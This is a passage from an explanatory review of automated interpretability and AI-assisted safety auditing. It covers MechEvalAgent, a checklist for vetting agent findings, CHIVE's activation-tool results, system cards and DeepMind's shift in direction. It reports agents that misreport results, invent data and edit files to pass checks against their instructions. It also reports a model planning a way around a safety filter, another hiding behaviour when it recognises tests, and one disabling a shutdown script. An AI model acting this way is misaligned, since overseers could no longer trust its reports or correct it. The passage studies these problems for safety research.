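- An agent replicating the IOI study wrote that its results "strongly supports" the expected circuit. Its own test gave the circuit a score of −4.2 percent of the full model's preference for the right name, so on average the circuit slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered of the original paper.
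- An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model. It had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full data set gave 0.72. The correct figure was better, but readers had no way to know what the reported one measured.
- A published project on removing concepts from language models reports probing experiments and tests of resistance to attack, but its repository contains no code for either.

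People wrote the last of these, so the problem isn't limited to agents. Outsiders can't check experiments when the code is missing, though the experiments may still have been run. Missing code is more suspicious when agents did the work, because Llama 2 invented function outputs in FIND and Goodfire's agents made up data.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80 percent of its checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems they found, plus 51 they missed. Versions that could not run code agreed with the reviewers about 45 percent of the time. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to evaluate an agent's project and about an hour to evaluate a human's, while the reviewers averaged 2.2 hours.

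The agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most checks pass. Consistency checks failed 27 percent of the time. If the reviewers failed a similar share, an evaluator that passed every consistency check would agree with them on about 73 percent of those checks. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. Some of the 51 extra problems reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant.

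In one of the 20 problems that only people found, an agent reported that a neuron supported its theory across a range of multilingual tasks, with a value of +0.13, but this number came from the translation task alone. MechEvalAgent also made mistakes. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it occasionally altered code that it was supposed to rerun exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and monitored the changes.

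### Deciding whether to accept a finding

No single test catches every kind of error, so a finding that matters should pass several. This order puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Match every number in the report to code and a saved output. Reject any claim whose experiment is missing, and check how many examples each result used.
2. Compare the conclusion with the measurements. A second model can do the first pass, but a person should look at the results that count most heavily against the finding.
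3. Ask the same model about the component without tools or evidence. If it gives the same answer, treat the finding as recalled until it passes a test on a model or task that the agent can't have read about.
4. Scramble the evidence completely and run the agent again. It should report that it can't find a pattern. If it reaches the original conclusion, reject the finding.
5. Give a one-shot explainer the same evidence, and a model without access to the internals the same inputs and outputs. If they do equally well, the finding may be true, but it is no evidence that the experiments or the internal tools helped.
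6. Rerun the code in a fresh session that can't see the report, with the original files locked. Reject the finding if its main result doesn't recur.
7. Have someone other than the agent choose an intervention and write down the expected result in advance. Include a random component of the same kind as a control, and use new inputs.

Researchers should also run the agent on planted cases that resemble the real task, including some with exceptions and some with no pattern to find. The share it gets right helps them decide how strict the other tests need to be. Suppose the tests together pass 95 percent of correct findings and 10 percent of wrong ones. If half of the agent's findings are correct before testing, about 90 percent of those that pass will be correct. If only one in ten is correct, the figure falls to 51 percent. Planted cases probably overstate how often an agent is right about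 a real network.

A finding that passes every test except the intervention can still be a useful hypothesis, and researchers should publish it as one. They should accept it as an explanation only for the models and kinds of input they tested it on.

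## Relying on AI to explain AI for safety

Even a well-tested explanation of one component falls far short of showing that a model is safe to release. OpenAI presented its 2023 labels as a step towards closing that gap. They were part of a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The plan was attractive because better models would write better explanations, so understanding could keep pace as models advanced. OpenAI hoped eventually to check its largest models for safety problems before and after release, but admitted that its techniques were far from detecting dishonesty.

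The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models write better explanations. In OpenAI's results, average scores rose with the explainer's capability, but for dictionary features, a stronger explainer hardly raised detection scores. Larger subject models are also harder to explain, at least one neuron at a time. The argument therefore holds only if explainers improve faster than their subjects become harder to explain, which these results don't establish.

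Some proposals would give the explainer more responsibility. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), published on an Oxford University site, describes an agent that turns a user's plain-language correction into a hypothesis about which component is at fault, then chooses how to repair it. A wrong explanation would lead to a wrong change in the model.

### What the strategy has to deliver

How much of a model the labels need to cover depends on the claim. One well-tested feature is enough to claim that a feature linked to deception was active in a particular conversation. A researcher who claims that the model has no mechanism for deception needs labels for everything in it, including whatever the dictionary leaves out.

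Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and the labels would reveal it 60 percent of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 0.04.$$

That is useful but not a guarantee. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous mechanism is as easy to label as any other.

Labels must also be accurate on inputs unlike those used to write them, because a model may behave differently in deployment. And the findings have to affect a decision, such as whether to change the training or delay a release. Labels add nothing to a finding that anyone could have reached by reading the model's answers, even if the finding is correct.

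### Errors that the explainer and scorer share

Two models from the same family have probably learned from similar data, so they may make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for chance. It finds that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. This weakens OpenAI's argument, because as models get better at explaining, it may become harder to find independent ones to check their explanations.

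Scoring labels against real activations gives some protection, because a label that both models accept still fails if the feature doesn't behave as the label predicts. Kim and colleagues, who use Llama both to write and to score labels, acknowledge that a model may favour its own output, but expect less bias when it classifies passages than when it judges quality.

Shared errors can still go undetected when models write the test passages, because the models may leave out the same cases. They can also go undetected when a model judges an explanation without any measurement to compare it with.

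The explainer and scorer may also interpret a label differently from people. Suppose a feature responds to "subject to" and "notwithstanding", and the explainer labels it "formal hedging". A scorer that interprets the phrase the same way could predict the activations well, while a human reader would look for "perhaps" and "possibly". The label could score well and still mislead people, because no person is involved in the scoring. OpenAI also notes that a neuron may represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

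A label can be readable and predictive but still too general to show a developer which of several features to monitor. McCann argues that when several features are active on similar text, scoring favors labels that fit the whole group. Testing labels against the effects of interventions helps, but the same label may correctly predict the effects of several related features.

### Little evidence about rare behaviour

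The behaviour that matters most for safety may be very rare. If a feature is active on one token in 10 million, the usual sample of 10 million tokens contains one example on average, and collecting 40 examples takes about 400 million tokens. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 labels that a judge model had scored 0. Features active on less than 0.001 percent of tokens accounted for 18 percent of these failures. Poor reference labels accounted for another 43.5 percent, so the labels used to judge an explainer can also be unreliable.

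More text won't necessarily help, because a large corpus contains many stories about people who deceive each other but few or no examples of the subject model deceiving its user. A label written from those stories may describe them accurately without showing what the feature does when the model itself acts. OpenAI warned that its labels describe correlations and leave out the mechanism behind them, so even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unusual text.

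An explainer might also mislead people deliberately. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan suggests using this kind of research to study sabotage by agents.

### Ways to check the explainer

The best way to check an explanation is to intervene on the subject model and measure its behaviour. The result doesn't depend on whether the explainer and scorer agree, though a model may still have to count the refusals or other responses. This works only for behaviour that researchers can produce safely and often enough to measure.

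Another option is to score labels with a weaker model, such as an older or smaller one that researchers have more reason to trust. It may be less able to guess what a vague label means, so the explainer would have to be explicit. But it will also fail some good labels, since small models score the same labels lower than larger ones do. It is unclear how well this would work for safety.

Researchers can also compare several explainers, as Kim and colleagues did with three. Suppose each explainer mislabels 20 percent of features. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8 percent of features. If half of each explainer's errors come from a cause that all three share, such as a missing example, all three are wrong on at least 10 percent. Using models from different developers isn't enough to make the errors independent if the models all see the same passages. The scorer should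 also be independent of the explainers. Van der Ben and colleagues used one that had written none of the labels.

Human auditors don't share the models' tendencies, but they can check only a small sample of labels. If they check 100 random labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 percent, because at that rate about one in 20 such samples would contain no errors. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, a 3 percent error rate would mean about 3,900 wrong labels. Random audits are good for estimating average quality, but the labels behind a safety decision need a separate audit.

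An automated audit must itself be checked. Tan, who worked on the evaluation agent MechEvalAgent, says the bottleneck has shifted from running experiments to trusting the agents that run them. He believes automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too, but adds that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate the agents that would do it.

### CHIVE: comparing the tools with a plain transcript

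*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools that read activations help explain behaviour that nobody planted in a model. Its pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a subject model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause.

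In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses because the parameter names misled it. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved the rate by at most 15. A predictor model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true, without running the edit.

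Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE that listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token with their labels from Neuronpedia. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma (guessing gives 0.5):

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
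| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With labelled SAE features | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help on a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, either. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made no clear difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts.

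The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the cause was explicit in the autoencoder's output for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

The descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. Gemma once filled in the streaming channel "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the descriptions revealed that Gemma had memorised an explanation of a piece of code and would repeat it even without the surrounding context.

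This is strong evidence against assuming that an agent with access to activations understands a model better. It is consistent with Pando, where labelled SAE features gave no reliable benefit. But the test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and it excludes behaviour that occurs less than 30 percent of the time, so it provides little evidence about rare dangerous acts. The predictors also couldn't intervene on activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

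A common defence is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. Karvonen's group described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate that work, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Karvonen's group knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, it makes sense to ask a model for hypotheses before searching the activations.

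### Automated explanations in system cards

Anthropic already uses such tools in its system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features to investigate the model's behaviour.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger effort. Anthropic began with a list of concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline built contrasting sets of examples to find SAE features that matched these concepts. This avoids labeling every feature in the dictionary, but it can miss dangers that are not on the list. Anthropic also added features it noticed during its investigations.

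It then ran the features on transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. If ordinary transcripts resemble that set, one feature will flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 ordinary transcripts. A Claude-based system therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. Because one Claude model was helping to examine another, errors common to both could have affected which transcripts people saw.

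The pipeline found a case in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that revealed how its task would be scored. Anthropic reports that it sometimes corrected training problems found this way. It doesn't report how many of these problems a search of the transcripts alone would have found.

Anthropic also tested some features by steering. Strongly amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for login credentials, because it refused more often. Suppressing the feature also made the searching less likely, but in that case the model did the task normally. Someone who relied on the label would probably have expected amplification to make the behaviour worse.

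The card also quotes descriptions by an activation verbaliser, a model trained to put activations into words. Anthropic warns that these descriptions may include invented details, but treats a concept that appears in them consistently as solid evidence that it is present in the activations. In one transcript, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, while the verbaliser described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented getting around a check but did not regard doing so as wrong. Both tools' outputs are consistent with that interpretation, but neither shows that the model would have stopped if it had considered the plan wrong.

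### The positions of laboratories and critics

The CHIVE team raises this problem in its post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. A statement that a model "viewed" a bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back without that view. The team regards such causal claims as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them. It also notes that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. The team still considers the tools valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can.

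In a comment below the post, someone who is apparently Samuel Marks, the study's supervisor, says the result lowered his confidence in the tools' usefulness and reliability. The commenter argues that the tools are most useful where behaviour is hard to test. For example, a model might avoid serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it may be impossible to build a realistic test with the same stakes. But researchers can't easily check the tools' answers in such cases either.

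Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers changed direction in 2025. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, they say that near-complete reverse-engineering of networks is still far out of reach and that they have made SAE research a lower priority. They had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly this was not the case. They still find SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a data set to study it.

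Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Work on the model's internals clearly changed a safety conclusion here, but it didn't depend on labelling a whole dictionary of features, and SAEs did no better than the simpler steering method.

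The team also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen concept in a model's activations. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for judging methods by measurable tasks connected to a safety goal.

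Critics disagree about what should follow. In the comments on the DeepMind post, a long-standing sceptic who had left interpretability out of the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected to the new direction, arguing that a focus on near-term impact steers researchers away from the open-ended work that leads to major scientific advances. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should keep doing such work, but wants them to check regularly whether their ideas predict anything measurable.
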